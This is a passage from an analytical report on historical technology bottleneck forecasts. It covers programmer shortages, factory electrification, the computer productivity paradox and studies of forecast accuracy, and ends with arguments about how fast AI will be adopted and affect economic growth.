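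Many people on both sides had something to gain, since employers wanted visas and unions wanted to protect wages. But honest observers disagreed too. A study group convened by the Computing Research Association, which represents academic computing departments, was dismayed to find that computing professionals and social scientists were sharply divided. The professionals saw unfilled jobs and students with several job offers each, while the social scientists could not find a shortage in national data. The group agreed that the surveys were poor but added that this did not prove there was no shortage.

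### Was the backlog a brake?

Boehm's claim is harder to test than the job forecasts, because we can't observe how the 1980s would have gone with twice as many programmers. He must have been right in a narrow sense. Companies were waiting for programs they expected to profit from, and more programmers would have let some of them get those programs sooner. Public bodies probably suffered most. The Stanford team expected government agencies to lose their best people because of rigid pay scales, and an agency that couldn't pay more had to wait.

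The shortage of programmers may not have slowed computing much, though. Adding a request to the queue usually cost a department little, so the length of the backlog overstates how much software people would have paid for. The number of professional programmers and analysts also rose from about 12,000 in 1960 to about 275,000 in 1972, and they probably could not have been trained much faster without a large drop in quality. Computers did take a long time to raise productivity, but the reasons go well beyond a lack of programmers.

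The queue at central computing departments also sped up some adoption, because it gave engineers more reason to buy minicomputers and personal computers. Personal computers would surely have spread anyway once they were cheap, so the shortage explains only part of their growth. With more programmers, large organisations would probably have computerised somewhat faster in the 1960s and 1970s, but the shortage had little effect on the total number of computers.

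### The verdict

The most famous failed forecast about computers, that the world would need only about five, should not count as a failed bottleneck argument, because it predicted low demand, not a shortage of programmers. People also usually credit it to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, in 1943 without citing any record from the time.

The programmer bottleneck counts as **removed**. Pay was rising unusually fast in 1967, employers could not fill posts, and departments waited for software, so the shortage was real. Computing then grew far beyond what the old ratio of staff to machines would have allowed. One could argue for "moved", because analysts, experienced developers and support staff were scarce in turn, but those shortages did not stop people from buying and using computers.

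The bottleneck took about 17 years to remove, counting from 1967 to 1984, when manufacturers sold more than 6 million personal computers to people, most of whom had no programmer. The end date is a judgement, since only 8.2 per cent of American households had a computer in 1984. Counting to 1990 instead would make it 23 years.

The 1997 forecast of a long and worsening shortage counts as **never binding**, though with less confidence. Some computing salaries jumped by 10 per cent or more that year, so employers were competing for staff. But from 1983 to 1997, pay in computing jobs rose no faster than in other professions. The boom ended in 2000, and by 2003 the number of full-time programmers had fallen by 29 per cent, though some had probably only changed job titles.

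## Why did electricity and computers take so long to raise productivity?

Computers took decades to raise productivity, and the usual explanation is an integration bottleneck, meaning that firms first had to reorganise around the technology. Economists measure the effect with labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, and total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together. The precedent they most often cite is the electric motor.

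### From one motor to a motor on every machine

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to rows of machines below. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. The belts passed between floors through holes that also let fire spread.

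American factories began using electric motors around 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the shafts and belts where they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The swap suited small workshops because small steam engines wasted coal. One lecturer calculated in 1891 that a workshop could buy five horsepower of electricity for the daily wage of the man who would otherwise tend its engine. Large steam engines were efficient, so a big factory had little reason to change unless it could bring in cheap power from a distant river.

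The next step was group drive. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to sort their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Managers could then shut down one group while the others ran, and put related work in the same shop. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of the product, so even the largest saving was less than 1 per cent of that cost.

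Unit drive put a motor on each machine, which removed the need for shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space where the belts had been. Buildings could be lighter because their roofs no longer carried tons of shafting. In the 1920s firms built single-storey factories through which materials moved in a line (David and Wright 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*).

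In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, collected manufacturers' reports on electric driving, which often showed output rising by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A 25 per cent rise cuts the cost of those inputs per unit by a fifth, far more than a factory could save on coal. Speakers at engineering meetings tend to report successes, so the average gain was probably smaller. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

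### Why did owners wait?

The best evidence on timing comes from census figures reproduced in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. In this table, "direct drive" means engines and water wheels that turned machinery without electricity, and both productivity columns are rebased to 1899.

| Year | Direct drive (million horsepower) | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Electric share | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
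|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 9.3 | 33.8 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1909 and 1919 manufacturers added 11 million horsepower of motors and retired almost none of their old equipment. The electric share of power capacity for 1929 is somewhat inflated, because unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor, needs five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, in which several machines share one. Still, output per hour grew by about 1 per cent a year until 1919 and by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s.

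The economic historian Paul David gave the standard explanation in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He blamed "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Suppose an old factory can make a batch of shoes for $80 in running costs. A new electric factory could do it for $65, plus $25 to pay for the building and machines, or $90 in all. A newcomer would build the electric factory, because a new one of the old type would cost $80 plus $25, or $105. But the owner of the old factory has already paid for it, so he compares $90 with $80 and keeps it until it wears out.

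Owners had other reasons to wait. Toolmakers still designed most machines for belts. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple, but they ran at one speed, which was a serious defect until factories began to use more specialised machines. David adds that the country had to train architects and engineers who knew how to lay out the new kind of plant. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, points to finance and infrastructure as reasons many manufacturers in North Carolina did not electrify. Damron also finds that the factories that did electrify gained in productivity and output relative to the rest.

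Infrastructure is the main alternative to integration as an explanation. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves, which few small firms could afford. In 1919 they bought the power for 57 per cent of it from utilities. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. Power therefore became cheap just before the productivity boom.

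Britain's experience helps distinguish between the two explanations. The country built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories improved faster after 1929 than in the five years before, which supports the infrastructure explanation. But by the end of the 1930s, British manufacturers had caught up with American ones in using electric power. David and Wright think a country that adopts a technology later can avoid many of the leader's mistakes. If so, part of the American delay was time spent learning how to build an electric factory, and the British did not have to repeat that learning.

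Electricity was only part of the reason American factory productivity grew so quickly in the 1920s. David and Wright note that the United States had just ended mass immigration from Europe, and that industrial wages, after inflation, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective and kept their workers longer. Britain electrified too, but total factor productivity in its factories grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with more than 5 per cent in the United States in the 1920s.

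### Solow's joke and David's reply

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Stand-Up Economist, *Solow's computer age quote*). The figures supported him. American labour productivity grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

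David replied that it was too early to expect computers to raise productivity much. In 1900, about 20 years after Edison's lamp and first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power. David's paper appeared in 1990, about 20 years after the first microprocessor. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the paper, he suggests that someone in 1900 could have made Solow's joke about dynamos.

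Many people have read David's comparison of computers with electricity as a forecast of a computer boom, but he rejected that reading in 2000. He had meant only that it was too early to be disappointed, and he thought nothing guaranteed that a surge would come or that it would follow the same curve as electricity's. This is sensible, but he set no date by which the lack of a surge would have proved him wrong.

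Part of his case is simple algebra. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of production by a share s, and a share D of output uses it. Average cost is then 1 − sD, and productivity grows at the rate

g = s × (dD/dt) / (1 − sD)

If D, the share of output that uses the method, follows the S-shaped curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, and s is 0.3, productivity growth is fastest when D is about 54 per cent. Growth is then six times as fast as when D was 5 per cent. Electric motors passed the halfway mark shortly before 1920, and the surge in factory productivity followed.

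A related answer to Solow is that computers weren't everywhere, because they made up only a small share of the capital stock. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) includes this among the common explanations. David cites the economist Daniel Sichel's figures for 1987 to 1993. Computer hardware earned about 0.9 per cent of national output and its stock grew by 17 per cent a year, while software earned 0.7 per cent and grew by 15 per cent. Multiplying each share by its growth rate and adding the results gives a contribution to growth of 0.26 of a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss. David accepts the arithmetic but objects that it can't explain why productivity growth collapsed. He is right, but his own analogy can't fully explain the collapse either, because it began in the early 1970s, when few firms had spent much on computers.

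### What buyers have to invent for themselves

In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein introduced the term "co-invention" for the inventing that users must do before a new technology is useful to them. A bank and a hospital can buy the same computer, but each has to work out its own software, procedures and division of work. When Bresnahan and Greenstein studied firms moving from mainframes to networks of smaller machines, they found that those with the most complicated systems tended to wait, because adapting was hardest for them. Cheaper hardware helps such firms only a little when most of their cost is redesign.

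Suppliers can do some of this work. From 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

Many offices bought personal computers without redesigning their work. David describes firms that used them as terminals for the old mainframe, so they paid for both systems and kept the old routines. As with group drive, they added new equipment on top of the old. He also blames software makers, who kept adding features that most people never used but had to work around.

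Redesigning work also distorts productivity statistics, an effect Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. For example, an imaginary firm has 100 workers, who produce goods worth 100 a year. For two years, it moves ten of them from making goods to redesigning the work and training their colleagues.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Output the statistics count | Investment they miss |
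|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 112 | 0 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises by 24 per cent, tracing a J-shaped curve. But the firm was as productive as before in years 1 and 2, because it was also producing new procedures worth 10 a year, which the measure leaves out. The figure for year 3 overstates the gain, because part of the extra 12 is a return on that uncounted investment of 20. If the firm needs a return of 4 a year to justify the investment, its true gain in efficiency is 8.

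### David or Gordon?

American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. It stayed high until the mid-2000s and has been slow since, according to the Cato Institute's *Understanding the Growth Slowdown*. Labour productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, according to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025). It then grew by roughly 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about 1.3 per cent a year over the next decade. Nine years at the higher rate left output per hour about 13 per cent above where the earlier rate would have taken it.

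Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, had been the best-known sceptic. He thought computers mattered less than electricity, the combustion engine and indoor plumbing, and in the late 1990s he argued that most of the new growth came from the factories that made computers. That argument held up poorly, because retail and wholesale firms turned out to have some of the largest productivity gains. Arena Magazine attributes those gains to redesign, as David had expected, and its main example is Walmart's supply chain.

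Gordon better predicted what came next. In 2000, David listed developments that might bring a sustained surge in productivity: hand-held devices linked to networks, firms exchanging orders and invoices electronically, and people working from home. Most of these became widespread, but productivity growth fell back to about its pre-1995 rate.

The electric and computer booms each lasted about ten years, so the computer boom's short length does not by itself weaken the analogy. Total factor productivity in American factories grew by 5.3 per cent a year in the 1920s and by about 2 per cent a year from 1929 to 1937. Even the slower rate was nearly three times the rate before 1909, whereas the computer boom left no lasting rise in productivity growth.

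The J-curve explains little of the productivity slowdown after 2004. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the hidden investment that goes with computers would put total factor productivity 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. That adds only about 0.3 of a percentage point a year to growth over the period, while growth slowed by about 1.5 points. The correction also raises growth before 2004, so it reduces the slowdown by less than 0.3 of a point.

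David was right that the gains would come late, and Gordon was closer on their size and duration. Someone could still argue that a second computer boom is coming, but a prediction with no date can't count as a success yet.

### Can a technology be everywhere and still do little?

Average adoption lags have shortened, which seems to show that bottlenecks have eased. Comin and Hobijn found a decline that began well before digital technology. By Fink and his co-authors' figures, the lag shrank by nearly four years per decade over the roughly one century between the telephone and the personal computer.

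But these lags measure when a technology arrives, which can be long before anyone uses it well. Electric motors reached American factories in 1883, 36 years before the productivity boom began. The share of factory power that was electric is also a poor guide to how well factories used electricity. That share had passed half by 1919, yet output per hour had grown no faster over the previous decade than before. Comin and another economist, Martí Mestieri, later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

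The objection therefore holds for electricity and computers, as it did for AT&T's switches, but it is weaker for a device like the clothes washer, which needs no reorganisation.

### The verdict

In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan made the integration argument about factories, saying that electric machine tools would make no permanent advance until manufacturers had designed the motor and the tool for each other. The limit he described was real but counts as **removed**. Owners knew about the gains from unit drive by 1901, yet most stayed with group drive through the First World War. Removing the limit took about 22 years, counting from Duncan's argument to 1926, when a General Electric engineer judged that individual motors predominated in newly installed equipment. Old buildings took longer, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962.

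The integration limit on computers also counts as **removed**, though with less confidence. Removing it took about ten years, counting from David's 1990 paper to 2000, by which time the gains had spread well beyond computer makers, or five years if the count stops at 1995, when growth picked up. Both figures understate the time, because by 1990 firms had been buying computers for more than 30 years. The limit could instead count as "moved", because a new shortage may have ended the boom. The slowdown after the mid-2000s affected many rich countries, and OpenMind describes its causes as not understood. Unless someone identifies the input that ran out, it is at least as likely that the boom ended because firms had used up the easiest gains.

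## How often did complementary innovation remove the limit?

Eleven forecasts about the telephone, the car, aviation, computing and factory electricity have a verdict. The years in the table run from the forecast until use passed the limit or the remedy came into ordinary use. A question mark means the verdict is a close call.

| Forecast limit | Date | Scarce input | Verdict | What removed it | Years |
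|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone service | 1917 | Operators | Removed | Automatic switches, with callers dialling | 20 |
| Cars and buses | 1906 | Drivers who understood engines | Removed | Simpler cars, garages, owners at the wheel | 8 |
| Cars outside towns | 1903 | Good roads | Removed | Light, tough cars | 17 |
| Electric cars outside towns | 1900 | Charging points | Held | Nothing, for about a century | – |
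| Private planes | 1945 | Flying skill | Never binding | – | – |
| Private planes | 1945 | Landing fields | Never binding (?) | – | – |
| Air travel | 1982 | Airport capacity | Removed | Quieter airports and hours | 18 at most |
| Computing | 1967 | Programmers | Removed | Packaged software, personal computers | 17 |
| Computing | 1997 | Computing graduates | Never binding (?) | – | – |
| Electric machine tools | 1904 | Redesigned tools and factories | Removed | A motor on each machine, new layouts | 22 |
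| Gains from computers | 1990 | Reorganised firms | Removed (?) | Firms redesigned their work | 10, or 5 |

Of the eleven limits, seven were removed, one held, none moved, and three were never binding because the shortages never arrived. Excluding those three, seven of eight limits were removed, and the median removal took 17 years. The airport case counts as innovation only loosely, since airlines mostly added flights where there was already room.

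On a stricter count, complementary innovation removed only three of the eleven limits: roads, airports and factories. Two others may never have been binding, since AT&T could have hired the women it turned away and car owners could always drive themselves. Another two may have moved rather than disappeared, since analysts and support staff ran short after programmers did, and some new shortage may have ended the computer boom.

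Neither count gives the true rate at which bottlenecks are removed. Even if the eight real shortages were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval around seven out of eight would run from about 47 per cent to almost 100. These cases are far from random, because they come mostly from technologies that people in rich countries now use all the time. Those technologies could hardly have become so common if a shortage had stopped them.

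An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 technologies run into a real shortage, and 30 overcome it while the other 70 stall. If later writers mention each technology that spread twenty times as often as each one that stalled, there will be 600 mentions of technologies that spread for every 70 of technologies that stalled. About 90 per cent of the mentions will then be about shortages that were overcome, even though only 30 per cent of the shortages were.

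### Which forecasts people remember

People like to quote pessimists who were wrong about something famous, and *predictions that missed the mark*, the list with the four-million version of the Daimler story, is one of many collections of such quotes. A book chapter called *The Perils of Prediction* gives some of the usual examples, including a London professor who thought passengers on fast trains would suffocate. It then argues that predictions of too much change are more numerous and more influential. One of its examples is an 1890 forecast that Americans would have burned all their trees by 1920. That forecast could equally be classed as pessimistic, because it used a fixed coefficient, assuming that every household would go on burning wood.

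Some lists of failed predictions also include general rules based on them. After collecting famous wrong predictions, Quartz concludes that experts tend to get the direction of change right and its pace, form and uses wrong. That may be true, but a list of failures can't show it, because it leaves out the experts who got the pace right.

Warnings that proved right rarely get into these collections. For example, the only limit in the table that held has no famous quotation attached to it. Edward Warner also correctly doubted that 20,000 people would fly to work in Manhattan, and his doubts survive in a student newspaper.

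When a technology fails, people rarely look for those who doubted it. AT&T offered a telephone with a picture screen from 1964, and a 1969 study for the company forecast 3 million of them in the United States by 1985, bringing in $5 billion. Few customers wanted to pay to see the person they were calling, so any warning in 1969 that the network could never carry that many pictures would have gone untested. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, tells the story in his 1989 book *Megamistakes* (passage reproduced in *quote dump for megamistakes*).

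Warnings that people act on cause a different problem, because the response can prevent the predicted outcome. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to a better decision than people would have made without it. Gherardi's 1917 memorandum on the operator shortage succeeded by that standard, because AT&T responded by automating, even though the telephone system never ran out of operators.

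Correct forecasts also need careful interpretation. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts to argue that correctly predicting an extreme success can be a sign of poor judgement. Someone who constantly makes extreme predictions will catch the rare successes that cautious people miss, but will be wrong about most other things. Someone who always predicted that the limit would fall would have been right about seven of the eight real shortages in the table without knowing anything about telephones or roads.

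### How accurate are technology forecasts in general?

A better method is to collect forecasts first and check them afterwards. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, did this with Americans' predictions about new technologies and their effects. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and experts did little better than anyone else. "Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments", a chapter in the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, breaks Wise's results down into 18 areas. Accuracy was highest for new materials (78 per cent of 18 forecasts) and lowest for housing (18 per cent of 22), and the median across areas was 45 per cent.

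Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts of change and forecasts of no change. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the question about bottlenecks. If people were reliably too pessimistic about technology, as the quotation lists suggest, forecasts of no change should have been clearly less accurate. But people forecast no change for many reasons, including a belief that nobody wants the technology, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two groups were equally accurate. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of a technology less accurately than the technology itself. Forecasts of how far a technology will spread are probably more like forecasts of its effects.

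Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had thought very likely by 2000. Eight judges with scientific backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and Albright counted an average of 2 or lower as accurate. About 45 per cent of the forecasts met that standard. The figure was about 80 per cent in computing and communications and below about 50 per cent in every other field. The judges rated highly the forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere and rejected the ones about human hibernation.

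Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing already had a long record of falling costs and rising power, which forecasters could simply extend. Alternatively, Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts may have been easier. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely each forecast was, so there is no baseline for the scores. He still thinks the two men were badly overconfident, because they seem to have expected 90 to 95 per cent of their forecasts to come true.

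The main study of forecast timing is *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013). It tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon affected accuracy. Forecasters overestimated how long an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. Expert panels were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

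Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, then paid the same research group to study forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37 per cent) were correct, as were 12 of 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book. Early and late errors were again about even.

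The even split covers only technologies that eventually arrived. Mullins measures timing error from the forecast date to the date of the event, so forecasts of events that still have not happened, such as human hibernation, are left out. Including them would make the forecasts look more optimistic overall. This would fit Muehlhauser's impression, in *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists are often right about what is possible but expect it too early.

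Mullins's comparison of methods also needs caution. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and expert forecasts 16 per cent, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the comparison is mostly between that study and everything else. Most ceiling forecasts don't belong with the more successful numerical forecasts, even though they use numbers, because they extend the trend in the supply of the input but not in the amount needed per unit of use.

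Other studies of optimistic forecasts differ widely. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*, Schnaars estimated that only about 20 per cent of the optimistic new-product forecasts he examined were accurate, though he made an exception for computing. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" the magazine *Technology Review* had picked. Only four had sales above $10 billion, and the magazine had missed eight other large technologies.

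Arb Research scored the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent. In *the track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky considers these results respectable for people famous for something else. Luu, who took names from Wikipedia's list of futurists, found poor records throughout. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent accuracy on a list of predictions that Luu rescored at 7 per cent. Because scorers can differ this widely, the verdicts in the table are also approximate.

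None of these studies measured how often bottleneck arguments were right. They sorted forecasts by field, method, time horizon and author, but not by the forecaster's reasoning. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that both sides of the debate about long-range forecasting usually argue from hand-picked examples, and the evidence on bottlenecks is hand-picked too. To measure a rate, someone would have to collect, say, every shortage warning printed in twenty years of trade journals, before knowing which came true, and score them all. Until then, a small set of cases can at most suggest why some limits fell and others did not.

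### Did somebody profit from removing the limit?

In all seven cases where innovation removed the limit, some firm or government stood to gain from removing it. AT&T saved wages, Ford sold cars to people who had no chauffeur, airlines filled planes, and software companies sold the same program many times. The one limit that held was the lack of roadside plugs, and an investor in plugs would have earned little while petrol cars were cheap.

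But a beneficiary is easy to find afterwards. Power companies, for example, would surely have liked to sell electricity to motorists. Better evidence comes from cases where the shortage stayed the same while the money for fixing it changed. Bad roads are one such case, because states built few good roads until motorists' fees and taxes helped pay for them. Still, Ford's profits did more than the states' revenue to remove this limit, because the Model T had spread widely before any state taxed petrol.

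Two shortages that this report doesn't judge separately also lasted when the institution facing them had no extra revenue to gain from solving them. American universities' shortage of computing teachers in the 1980s lasted about ten years. The FAA, which can't sell more flights by training more controllers, is still short of them in 2026.

### Could users do the work?

Callers dialled their own calls, owners drove their own cars, and accountants built their own spreadsheets, so the supply of labour grew along with use. Atlas Obscura reports that most car owners in New York State had a chauffeur around 1908, and by 1914 chauffeurs were writing to magazines about being out of work. Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, concluded from the chauffeurs' example that knowledge gives people only temporary power, because others can learn what they know.

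Still, handing the work to users was not necessary, since the limits on cars and air travel were removed without motorists building roads or passengers landing planes. It was not clearly faster either. The three limits that users helped to remove took 15 years on average and the other four took about 17, but with so few cases that difference means little. Nor did it guarantee adoption, as the Ercoupe let beginners fly after a few hours of lessons, but the market for private planes then collapsed.

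How much users have to learn probably matters too. People can learn to dial a phone in minutes and to drive in days or weeks, but rearranging a factory requires an engineer.

### Physical, legal and demand limits

Physical limits tended to persist in one design while a rival design avoided them. Petrol cars avoided the electric car's short range, and tractors avoided the weight of steam engines. Watt's condenser is the exception because it removed the fuel limit from steam engines themselves, but that took half a century.

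The table can't show how often legal limits were removed, because none of its forecasts was mainly about a law. The scattered evidence is mixed. Congress raised the visa limit for skilled workers in response to employers' complaints. But rationing of landings at LaGuardia outlasted the general airport shortage, and American air traffic controllers must still be citizens under 31 when they apply. A rule is harder to invent around than AT&T's shortage of telephone operators was, and the rule's supporters may welcome the limit it imposes.

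When demand limits adoption, removing another bottleneck changes little, as the Ercoupe's makers found. The sociologist William Ogburn, quoted in Caslon Analytics' *Digital Environment guide*, had reasoned by analogy with the car that some families would have fewer children to afford an aircraft. Schnaars advised forecasters to ask who the customers are, what the product does for them that they can't already do, and what it costs.

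But demand depends on price, so this kind of limit can fall too. In 1968 about 4,000 fax machines were in business use, and one executive expected sales to reach 500,000 within a few years. The machines were expensive and could take all day to send ten sheets. By 1987 they were cheaper and much faster, and Americans bought almost 300,000 that year. Picture calls took even longer, and arrived as a feature of phones and laptops that people had bought for other reasons. Private planes never became cheap enough for demand to grow this way.

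Albright attributed the good computing forecasts to steadily falling costs. That explanation fits several of the limits that fell, namely the prices of the Model T, electric power before 1920, air travel and computers. Forecasters can see costs falling at the time, whereas they can mostly see that "somebody will profit" only afterwards.

Forecasters can also see in advance whether a working remedy exists, and in four of the seven cases one did when the forecast was made. Strowger's switch had been running in Indiana for 25 years, some owners already drove their own cars, American airports had room to spare, and factories with a motor on each machine were reporting large gains. Those four limits took 20, 8, 18 and 22 years to remove. The other three, where the decisive remedy was missing or unproven, took 17, 17 and 10 years. Limits with a working remedy were not removed any faster, so most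 of the wait in those four cases was for people to adopt a remedy that already existed.

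## What are the bottleneck arguments about AI, and what are the replies?

The best-known bottleneck argument about AI is that adoption will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades even if the models improve quickly. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, also expects slow change, because of regulators, sluggish industries and the people who work alongside AI. Charles Jones of Stanford and other growth economists have modeled a related idea mathematically, that an economy with some very fast parts still depends on its slow ones.

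Cowen and Jones are both optimistic about the technology, but they disagree with people who expect explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define as world output rising by more than 30 per cent in a year. The dispute is mostly about how much the slow parts matter and how long they will stay slow.

### Waiting for people and organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion is law firms taking up the tool in large numbers. Narayanan told O'Reilly that adoption moves at its own speed, which depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models.

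This is an integration argument, and electric factories are its best precedent. Its weakness, as with most integration arguments, is that a forecast of "decades" is hard to refute. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls its own view "almost tautological" and explains that it states this view because others believe the opposite.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI will diffuse slowly, but argues that gradual early effects don't imply that AI will resemble earlier technologies later on. This seems right, because any technology that spreads along an S-curve starts slowly, so a slow start is poor evidence about the steep part of the curve.

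A stronger reply is that AI can do some of the work of adopting AI. Buyers of earlier technologies had to redesign their own operations, as factories did when they installed electric motors, and this was hardest for firms with complicated systems. An AI system can write the program that connects it to a hospital's records and train the staff. If it does this well, the firms with the messiest systems gain most. The historical cases offer no real precedent for this, because people made all the complementary innovations in them.

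In the past, better designers would have saved time for the makers of electric machine tools, but less for factory owners, who were mostly waiting for their old plant to wear out. AI needs less new plant than electricity did, since it runs over the internet on computers that firms already own. But a firm also has contracts, job descriptions and managers who could lose out, and a good plan for reorganising does not settle who gives way. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) to dissolve human institutions. Cowen makes the same point, and would convince a doubter by having him sit in on a university's Faculty Senate meeting.

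New firms can avoid that quarrel, just as new manufacturers could avoid shafts and belts. Someone founding an accounting firm today can organize it around AI and hire a few accountants to handle what the software can't. Diffusion then depends on how fast customers leave the old firms. That could be quick in software or advertising, where switching is easy. It will be slower for hospitals and schools, and sometimes the law keeps newcomers out. Most American states, for example, don't let nonlawyers own law firms.

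### Cowen's drug regulator and his worst performer

Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that if AI produced good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, patients would not get ten times as many drugs, because the Food and Drug Administration would still approve them at its old pace. He told *The Economist* that the other limits matter more as AI improves. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) lists energy, data, regulation and human stupidity among the limits he names.

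A reply to the bottleneck argument has to explain how AI could raise the ceiling in the formula, for example by lowering *a*, the number of trials needed per successful drug. Suppose the country can run trials on 500 drugs a year and one in ten works, which gives 50 new drugs. Having ten times as many candidates wouldn't help by itself, because the country could still test only 500. But if AI picked better candidates, so that one in five worked, *a* would halve and the same trials would give 100 drugs. Larger planes reduce air traffic controllers' work per passenger in the same way. This gain is limited, though, because even if every candidate worked, there would be only 500 new drugs a year until someone found a faster way to test them.

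Cowen also borrows the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a process with many parts, one bad part can ruin the product, so the worst performer limits what the others can achieve. Cowen expects that performer to be human soon. A smarter AI model would then add little, because its human colleagues couldn't use the extra intelligence.

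This assumes that the human stays in the team. Telephone companies took operators out of the process of connecting calls rather than making them keep up with mechanical switches. Cowen exempts specialised calculations in which the machine needs no human partner, so the disagreement is about how much work will fall under that exemption.

AI may also supply the missing skill. Earlier skill shortages eased when people trained or when engineers made the tool easier to use, but once an AI model has learned a skill, developers can copy it for the price of the computing. Erdil and Besiroglu put that price at about $15,000 for each human-equivalent worker, using a middling estimate of how much computing a brain does. With an estimate ten times higher, they thought explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices. All the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million such workers,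 fewer than the American labour force. If AI did supply the skill, chips would be the scarce input until factories made many more of them, and the verdict on the skill limit would be "moved".

### Why slow sectors grow

Cowen's other main argument is the cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When an industry's productivity rises quickly, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their money on them. A larger share then goes to industries whose productivity barely improves.

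Suppose an economy initially spends half its money on software and half on nursing, and always consumes the two in fixed proportion. Software productivity rises by 10 per cent a year, while nursing productivity stays the same. The economy grows by about 5 per cent in the first year. After 25 years, software needs less than a tenth of the workforce and economic growth has fallen below 1 per cent, even though software productivity is still rising by 10 per cent a year. Cowen thinks much of the economy already resembles nursing in this example, because it is government-run or government-subsidised and slow to adopt new technology.

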